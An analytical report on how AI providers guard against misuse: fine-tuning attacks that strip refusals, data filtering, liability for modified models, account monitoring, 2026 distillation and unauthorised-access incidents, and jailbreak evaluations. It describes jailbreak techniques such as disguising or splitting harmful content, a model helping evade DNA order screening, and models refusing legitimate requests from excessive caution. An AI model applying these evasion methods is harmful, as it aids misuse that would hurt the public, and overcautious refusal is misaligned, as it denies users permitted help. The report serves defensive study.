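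Screening the training data is better suited to catching openly harmful examples, if the screen is good. In 2023, the screen on OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. OpenAI's separate moderation tool, which any developer could use, flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when the researchers gave it the usage policy and a grading guide, so a much better screen was already possible.

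Even a perfect detector of harmful text would pass the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, because they contain little or nothing harmful. It would also struggle with scientific data that can be valuable or dangerous depending on which laboratory uses it. Screening requires providers to inspect customers' data, which raises privacy and trade-secret concerns. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider has to check the customer's grader as well as the data, because the grader determines which answers the training rewards. Innocent-looking tasks could be paired with a grader that favours harmful solutions.

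The provider can also limit what the customer may adjust. Some services change only a subset of the model's parameters. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes this method as cheaper than changing all of them and says it needs less data. For Gemini, customers choose the size of this subset (called an adapter), the number of passes through the data, and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Google recommends using the default settings for a first attempt.

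Sensible default settings help preserve a model's refusals when honest customers fine-tune it. When Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2 on harmless data, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened its refusals more. Limiting these settings does less to stop attackers. In 2023, OpenAI's service let customers control only the number of passes through the data, and the fine-tuning attack still worked. Restricting customers to a small adapter probably limits the new skills a model can learn more than it protects refusals. Google says larger adapters can learn more complex tasks, whereas removing Llama-2's refusals took only five updates.

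Providers can add safety examples, which show the model declining harmful requests, to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples alone, 91.8% of its answers got the worst grade for harmfulness, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning. Adding 50 safety examples cut the rate to 26.4%, and adding 100 cut it to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, adding 500 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to about 20%, and adding 1,000 brought no further improvement. The measure takes little effort and is worth having, but it restored only part of the safety that fine-tuning had removed.

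Because all of these controls can fail, the provider should test the tuned model before the customer can use it. The evaluations built into the tuning services mostly show whether the tuning achieved what the customer wanted. Google offers an optional evaluation after tuning, with fluency as the sample metric, and Microsoft runs evaluations on the customer's own validation data. A safety test has to compare the model's refusals before and after tuning, which is easy to automate. For dangerous fields, it also has to compare the model's skill, which is much harder. Such tests miss behaviour that appears only in circumstances the testers didn't try.

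If a fine-tuned model fails a test, the provider can try to repair it rather than end the customer's project. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes a repair that uses a single training example. It criticises some earlier methods for needing large, carefully selected data sets and a lot of computation, and others for relying on calibration data that limits how much they can restore. If a repair takes little computation, a provider could run it after every fine-tuning job, but repairing the model's refusals doesn't remove skills that the tuning added.

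Finally, the provider can run classifiers outside the model. The customer's training doesn't change them, so they still work even if the tuned model no longer refuses anything. They are the best protection against accidental loss of refusals, and providers of hosted models should offer fine-tuning only with them in place. The classifiers still have the weaknesses they have with an ordinary model, such as being unable to determine whose code a request involves. The provider also relies on them more after tuning, because a harmful request that previously had to get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers may then have to get past only the classifiers.

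### Testing the worst case before releasing weights

These controls don't bind anyone who has downloaded the weights, so the developer of an open-weight model can act only before release. The developer can test how dangerous the model could become through fine-tuning, or make it harder to fine-tune for dangerous uses.

OpenAI took the first approach with gpt-oss, released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For hacking, they trained it on security competitions in which players break into deliberately flawed systems.

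The tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have increased biological capability slightly but did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to the decision to release.

This is a far better test than counting the untouched model's refusals, which are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could turn it into. It covers both dangers, since the researchers removed the refusals and added as much skill as they could. But OpenAI was testing its own product, in two fields, with the training methods of 2025. Methods improve, and people can now train on the answers of stronger models. If an attacker finds a better method in 2027, OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people already have. The comparison with o3 is also dated, since OpenAI will retire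 o3 from its service on 11 December 2026. That doesn't make gpt-oss more dangerous, and arguably makes it less dangerous relative to the alternatives, but a comparison with o3 would be little help in judging the risk of releasing a much stronger model today.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The other approach is to build a model that never learned the dangerous material. Researchers including staff of AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They used a series of automated filters to remove text about dual-use biology from the training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to teach them the missing knowledge.

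Earlier defences, added after the main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biothreat-related text. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The difference in resistance is unsurprising because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to change how it responds, whereas an attacker using a filtered model also has to supply the knowledge.

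The study's models were small by frontier standards, and its tests measured knowledge only as a proxy for the ability to cause harm. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that was included in a prompt or found by a search tool. Many people run models with web access, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test, so this is a serious gap. Filtering seems less promising against hacking, because a model that understands software well will be able to find flaws in it, and no developer would remove programming from the training data.

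Filtering also hinders legitimate scientists, because a model that lacks knowledge of immune escape is little help to someone designing a vaccine against a changing virus. Filtering suits general-use models better than specialist ones. A developer could release a filtered open-weight model to everyone and offer the unfiltered version only as a hosted service to vetted laboratories.

People continue to publish open-weight models with weakened safeguards. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a November study of how to repair such models, evaluated nine models from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the family of the Chinese model Qwen3-1.7B, all selected from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share weights. Some were ordinary adaptations, while the makers of others had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data. The selection favoured well-documented models and deliberately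 included unsafe ones, so it can't show how common unsafe models are. It does show that a company can adopt someone else's tuned model without repeating the safety work. A repair helps that company, but someone who chose a model because it doesn't refuse will not install one.

### Who answers for a modified model

If a company fine-tunes another company's model and the result does harm, either company could be responsible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls the company that made the original model the upstream developer and anyone who modifies it a downstream developer. Downstream developers can be individuals or large corporations.

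The upstream developer knows the original model but can't predict every modification, while the downstream developer knows what it changed but may lack the access or information to judge the risk. Williams and colleagues compare three options for governments: put duties on downstream developers, require upstream developers to guard against risky modifications, or pass no new rules and instead clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance. They expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. For downstream developers, they would start with voluntary guidance and add targeted duties only where modifications can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties might include testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

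This order makes sense for hosted models, where the upstream developer runs the training and can stop it. It works less well for open weights, because upstream duties can require a worst-case test or filtered data before release, but only the modifier can act afterwards. Williams and colleagues also warn that upstream duties could make developers overly restrictive, and that direct duties would burden small firms most.

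It was initially unclear when the European Union's AI Act would treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a test based on computing power. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's ordinary duties, such as documentation, cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

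The one-third test is simple and spares the thousands of firms that make small adaptations. It also tracks added skill to some extent, since teaching a model a lot generally takes a lot of computation, but it has almost no connection to whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Meta trained Llama-2 on about two trillion tokens, so a third of the computation corresponds to roughly 670 billion tokens. If each of Qi and colleagues' ten examples was 500 tokens long, five passes through them used 25,000 tokens, less than one twenty-millionth of that threshold. The 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack would also fall far short of it.

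A second test, based on what the modification does, would close this gap. It could apply to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a model above some level of capability, or who trains one on designated dangerous data, however little computation they use. This test would be harder to apply than a count of operations, and an individual working at home could ignore it. But it would cover companies that sell or host such models, and regulators can find those companies more easily.

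### A vaccine laboratory with pathogen data

Suppose a vaccine laboratory has measured how thousands of mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies. It wants to have a frontier model fine-tuned on these measurements to design a vaccine that will still work after the virus mutates. The laboratory is genuine and has passed every check.

Data screening would correctly flag the measurements, but the project depends on them, so the provider can't remove the dangerous examples and train on the rest. A test of the tuned model would show that it predicts immune escape better than before, which is what the laboratory asked for. The outside classifier would block many of the laboratory's questions unless the provider loosened it. Adding safety examples to the training data could preserve refusals of obviously criminal requests, but someone who wanted a more dangerous virus could ask for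 the same predictions as the vaccine designers.

The provider should therefore first ask whether the laboratory needs a tuned general model. The model might be able to look up the measurements in a database whenever a scientist asks a question. The data would then stay out of the weights, and the laboratory could cut off access or record every look-up. This works if the scientists mostly need to find and compare results, but less well if they need predictions about mutations that nobody has measured, because those predictions depend on patterns across the whole collection.

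For those predictions, a small specialised model may match or outperform a frontier model. It couldn't plan experiments or explain to a novice how to run them, so a thief would gain less from it, though it would still be dangerous if an expert used it. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their proposal for frontier AI and suggest more targeted regulation for them. The laboratory's own oversight, and any biosecurity rules that apply to the laboratory, would therefore have to cover the tool.

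If only a tuned frontier model meets the laboratory's needs, the provider should treat it as a new model with its own risk assessment, even if the training took an hour. The provider should keep the weights on its own servers, limit use to named scientists on this project and delete the model when the project ends. It should also bar the laboratory from offering the model to collaborators who haven't passed the same checks. If the assessment finds that the tuned model could help design a pandemic virus and the provider can't reduce that risk with enough confidence, it should refuse the laboratory's request.

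## Monitoring accounts after access is granted, and failures on record

A provider that approves a vaccine laboratory still has to notice if someone else starts using the laboratory's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole several API keys. These keys let a program use an account without anyone logging in. The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have helped, because the owner was also a victim.

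Employees can also change after approval, and some purposes become clear only over many requests. One studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. These characters talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

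### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Monitoring starts with stored records, which software searches for patterns within and across accounts. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra use context from other conversations, which should help against harmful projects split into innocent-looking parts.

The results can feed into a risk rating. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more security requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and its monitoring systems take in more context for them. Two people could therefore ask for help checking the same published flaw, and only the one with the lower rating would get it. This is a sensible step short of closing an account, since an honest user with a mistaken rating loses only some answers. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what raises a rating or whether users learn of it, so a defender who gets more refusals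 than her colleagues may not know why.

People then have to look at the serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts involved. Identifying the operator matters because banning one account does little to an organisation that has thousands.

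Anthropic can also repeat the initial check after granting access, by requiring an account holder to verify their identity if the account shows signs of resale or of use from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It can ban the account if the holder fails.

In its programme for security workers, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. The programme's instructions describe no appeal against a withdrawal, which gives little protection to a testing firm whose contracts depend on the model. Even if Anthropic must keep its detection methods secret, the firm should at least learn what kind of activity caused the decision and get a review by someone who didn't make it. Mistakes will occur, and OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to security.

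### Customers who don't want records

Security firms have good reason to ask for zero data retention, and so do hospitals, whose requests may contain patients' medical histories. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but if a suspicious pattern emerges a month later, investigators cannot go back and read the earlier requests.

Anthropic's compromise is to exempt some organisations in its security programme from retention, but only for internal work. If a company builds a defensive product on Claude for outside customers, Anthropic requires retention. This seems about right, because Anthropic knows the exempt organisation but not the product's users.

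Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. A hospital, for example, could keep patient data where it already protects such data. The scheme's value for monitoring will depend on whether customers can delete the records, as a malicious administrator would, and whether Anthropic can read them when it needs to. Storage that nobody can alter for a fixed period, and that reviewers can open only after an automatic alert, would address most of the concerns of Anthropic and its customers.

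Providers can also keep metadata about requests, such as their times and number, without keeping the text. Anthropic uses such metadata to find accounts that belong to resellers. Metadata might show that an account sends 10,000 requests every night, but not whether they concern vaccines or weapons.

A developer can lose some of this visibility when it sells a model through another company's platform. Anthropic's security programme requires human review of automated safety alerts by default, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. The platform with the weakest review therefore admits only customers who are allowed to leave no records, though these are presumably also the customers Anthropic trusts most. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must switch on data sharing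 with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Most of the controls Ansari surveys already have a technical basis in commercial products, but Ansari considers them ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. The failures of 2026 mostly involved more capable opponents.

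### February: 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Developers often train a small, cheap model on the answers of their own larger one, a method called distillation. A rival can do the same with answers it obtains under false pretences. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

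Many of the requests were unremarkable. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt, which any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the exchanges yielded 150–400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. It said this data could meaningfully improve a model.

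Identity checks were the weak point, since thousands of false customers passed them. Monitoring caught the abuse late, though Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic then shared technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. The abuse of security research programmes is worrying because they are supposed to screen applicants more carefully than ordinary sign-up does.

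### April: unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking capabilities. A few people in a private online forum gained access on the day the company announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had reportedly used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

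The weak point was supplier security. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group also used information that hackers had previously taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". Better vetting of the approved companies would not have kept this group out.

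Monitoring probably failed too. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, and Anthropic's reference to a "report" suggests the company may have learned of the problem from journalists. It isn't clear from the coverage how many requests the group made or whether Anthropic had noticed any of them.

David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have got in, which is a reasonable fear but not evidence of a breach. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos models and no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That report is less reassuring if Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover its suppliers' systems, where the known failure occurred.

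Anthropic now requires customers in its two offensive tiers to restrict outgoing network connections and disable API keys. In its defensive tier, it accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept none. A seven-day limit would have prevented the stolen key from being used for three weeks. But these rules apply to customers, and the April failure came through a supplier.

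### May: resellers and virology

The reseller cases that Anthropic has described involve its country restrictions, not the approval requirement for Mythos. The resellers offered generally available Claude models to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell them.

In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform hid their location and used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not see the content of their requests. Anthropic got some of its information from the platform developers' own use of Claude, through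 accounts outside that service.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Both identity checks and monitoring were weak, and the lack of retained records made monitoring harder.

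Another reseller's account looked like one customer but served more than a dozen, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them used Opus 5 to write, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed the work because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus. That may well have been the right decision based on the text, but Anthropic did not know who the user was.

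Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that people Anthropic meant to exclude could use its models, but they don't show that any of them built a weapon. In another case, a researcher working on bird flu got around the regional ban, but classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models. The researcher could use only the weakest models for it, and Anthropic thinks these provided mostly clerical help.

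### April to July: copying on a larger scale

The next reports on distillation gave much higher numbers. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June. In the letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

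In September, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The September report also covered other companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak; nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
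| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high if Moonshot's figure covers the full three months. The account counts are also incomplete, since most cover a single network or operation.

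Identity checks were again the weak point, and banning groups of accounts had a limited effect. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first group, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, according to Anthropic. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse camera footage of someone under surveillance, but Claude was handling the requests. Anthropic could not have vetted this user at sign-up because the user had never signed up with Anthropic.

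Two other companies show how hard the trade can be for the developer to see. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which requires no account. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company and probably used it to collect conversations for training.

These accusations rest largely on Anthropic's own evidence, such as network addresses and request metadata, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. Anthropic says that in the February cases, other companies in the industry sometimes confirmed seeing the same actors.

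### What Anthropic changed in the autumn

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that, based on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the measure as the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted. These tokens make up the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, which is especially useful for training a rival model.

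The percentage probably overstates the benefit to Anthropic. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained one model on Claude's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark and the second 71.8%. A rival that gets only summaries can therefore still train a capable programming model, though a weaker one.

One of the new measures stops customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation on which Claude's reasoning depends. Anthropic first applied it to API accounts created on or after 31 August, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, because distillation was most concentrated among new accounts. This in effect used account age as a simple risk rating. Established customers did not have to change their software, but anyone using an older account could still make such edits. Anthropic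 extended the rule to every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning now face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A company that sends a million honest requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked and have to pay for them. 许 also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Distillers pay for what they use, and the company says it gave up meaningful revenue, so a developer short of money would have a reason to monitor accounts less closely.

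### Misuse that nobody detected

These totals count only what someone detected. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by three companies in February and 151 million by Alibaba alone in September, but that doesn't show how fast copying grew, because Anthropic's detection may also have improved. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. If Anthropic reports more cases than its competitors, it may have more misuse, search harder or publish more of what it finds.

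Developers could estimate how many fraudulent accounts they miss by comparing independent searches. Suppose Anthropic finds 600 fraudulent accounts on a cloud platform, the platform's owner finds 500, and 300 are on both lists. The owner has found half of Anthropic's 600. If it finds half of all such accounts, there are about 1,000, and 200 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an account that is hard for one company to detect is likely to be hard for the other too.

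## Testing how reliable each safeguard is

The reliability of a safeguard covers how often it fails, against whom, after how much effort, and how long the test result stays valid. Anthropic could learn how often its monitoring fails by counting missed accounts, but it wouldn't learn from that count how hard the missed customers had worked to stay hidden, or whether the count would still hold after the next update.

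A claim such as "the classifier is 98% reliable" is more useful with details of the attackers' skill, how long they had, and when the test took place. For example, a developer might report that in October, novices who tried for up to ten hours got harmful answers to 2% of their requests. The same classifier might fail on half of the requests from an expert who had a month, and a new model in November could make both figures outdated. Developers also have to report how often the classifier rejects legitimate requests, because it could stop every attack by blocking everything.

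### Average scores and determined attackers

A filter's average block rate can greatly overstate how well it stops an attacker who looks for its weaknesses. Suppose a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. A casual user who sends one of them at random has a 1% chance of getting an answer. But the ten requests that got through may have something in common, such as an unusual way of disguising the subject. An attacker who notices this can disguise the other 990 in the same way, and the filter then fails almost every time.

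Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It drew prohibited hacking help from the model on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked in longer, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying whether the final version worked.

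An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, a model with a 99% chance of resisting each one would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. But jailbreak attempts, like repeated applications for access, are not independent.

Developers therefore have to measure the effect of an attacker's persistence rather than calculate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with automated attackers that read the model's answers and change tactics over several turns. If an attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

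Testers can also record how long an attack takes. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), for an imaginary AI assistant. Experts choose a set of harmful requests that represent the main routes to harm, and testers try to get them answered. A curve for each tester plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. If the curve stays flat for 40 hours and then jumps to the full set, the safeguards stop casual misuse but fail against a patient attacker. A single percentage would not show this difference. The testers need at least the means that a novice attacker would have, or the curve will make the safeguards look better than they are.

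### AISI's five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out a general five-step procedure for such tests. A developer could apply the steps to hacking roughly as follows.

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule from its policies into something the safeguards must achieve, and names the attackers it has in mind. "Customers may not attack other people's systems" might become "a customer with little hacking skill must not be able to get a working attack from the model".
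2. **Describe the safeguards.** System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers away from the model altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, for example by repairing newly found jailbreaks.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include fixed sets of test requests, automated attacks and red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
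4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Attackers keep developing new jailbreaks, so a good result on launch day can go out of date.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down its reasons and ideally lets relevant outsiders criticise them.

The developer chooses its own requirement, so it could follow every step and still choose one that is too weak or impossible to meet. AISI's example, that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, sets no numerical limit. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of the current kind, in which case no developer could meet this requirement as written. A limit on how much harmful help a given attacker can get in a given time would be easier to test.

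### What OpenAI's 91.5% measures

In September OpenAI announced that Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9–64.1%). Given these intervals, chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the difference. The way OpenAI built the test is a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

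Attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts with instructions to get past GPT models. OpenAI says it expected older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. Such a test favours almost any newer model. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks. The other half were presumably more like Astra's training data. OpenAI's card gives only a combined score, but separate scores for the two halves would have been more informative.

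The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In biology, Sol refused only 10.3% of the jailbreak prompts about severe harm, but responded safely to 94.3% of the severe requests in OpenAI's broader test. The 59% therefore doesn't mean that Sol helped with two out of five ordinary requests for hacking help.

OpenAI ran the jailbreak prompts on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. The results therefore describe one safeguard against a fixed list of attacks, and a real user would have had to get past the classifiers too. The results still show a large improvement. Astra was weakest on hacking, the field where OpenAI rates it "Critical". It refused 91.5% of the hacking prompts, compared with between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in the four sets on biology and violence.

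A high refusal score can also come from excessive caution. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may occur because it tends to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### Red teams with inside knowledge

OpenAI also tested Astra together with its other safeguards. It reran cyber jailbreaks from earlier tests and tried systematic variations of known attacks, but none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. A search for new methods, however, found jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and OpenAI added defences against them.

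One part of this automated work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The attackers could often see the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard rules. Criminals can't see either, so they would presumably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. But the chip hours measure how hard OpenAI searched and don't show how quickly it found the first jailbreak, which is closer to what a criminal would want to know.

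Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards. They could see which stage had blocked a request, so they could work on weak points more systematically than an ordinary user. OpenAI judges a jailbreak's severity first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, and then by whether the model is still capable while under attack. The second criterion is sensible because a jailbreak is of little use if it leaves the model too impaired to write an exploit. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria, though they might have found less serious weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say with this result how many hours they spent, so it is hard to infer how much effort a successful attack would take.

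Anthropic has given government testers still more help. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers early versions of the classifiers, internal documents and a list of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores during testing and compare versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected.

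The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Some disguised the harmful content or broke it into harmless-looking pieces, and others misled the classifiers with false context. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal. Anthropic repaired some weaknesses individually, but it restructured the whole system in response to one jailbreak, because a patch would have left the system open to similar attacks.

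Anthropic didn't publish a failure rate or the time each attack took. The exercise helped it improve the classifiers, but the public can't use it to estimate how reliable the classifiers became. The testers' privileges make this harder, since an attack that takes an expert a day with the classifier scores on screen might take an outsider weeks. A developer could measure the difference by giving a second team only an ordinary account and comparing the times.

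### A result that didn't carry over to the next model

GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and one of the older model's best results did not hold for an early version of the new one.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both models. In one test, it asks the model to help get an order past the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. With the biology classifiers switched off, pre-release versions of earlier models had refused every such request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

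SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported the problem on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model to the public on 17 November.

With the production safeguards on, the classifiers blocked every request to every version SecureBio tested. A tester who had seen only the finished product would have reported a 100% refusal rate both before and after the repair. But a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and developers sometimes switch them off for vetted users. A vetted user who turned malicious would then have faced a model that almost never refused. This is a good reason to ask, as SecureBio does, for both a version close to the one customers will use and one without safety filters or safety training.

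The weakness apparently extended beyond this test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how both new models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Developers should therefore retest safeguards whenever the model changes, even if the new model has nearly the same name. Continuous testing would also help. AISI has red-teamed OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, and OpenAI describes the arrangement as ongoing rather than tied to one launch.

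### Honest requests that safeguards refuse

OpenAI and SecureBio both measured false rejections in biology, which makes it possible to see what Astra's greater caution cost.

| Test and measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: harmful requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| SecureBio: benign requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI: severe requests answered unsafely | 5.7% | 0.2% |
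| OpenAI: dual-use requests answered unsafely | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: benign requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

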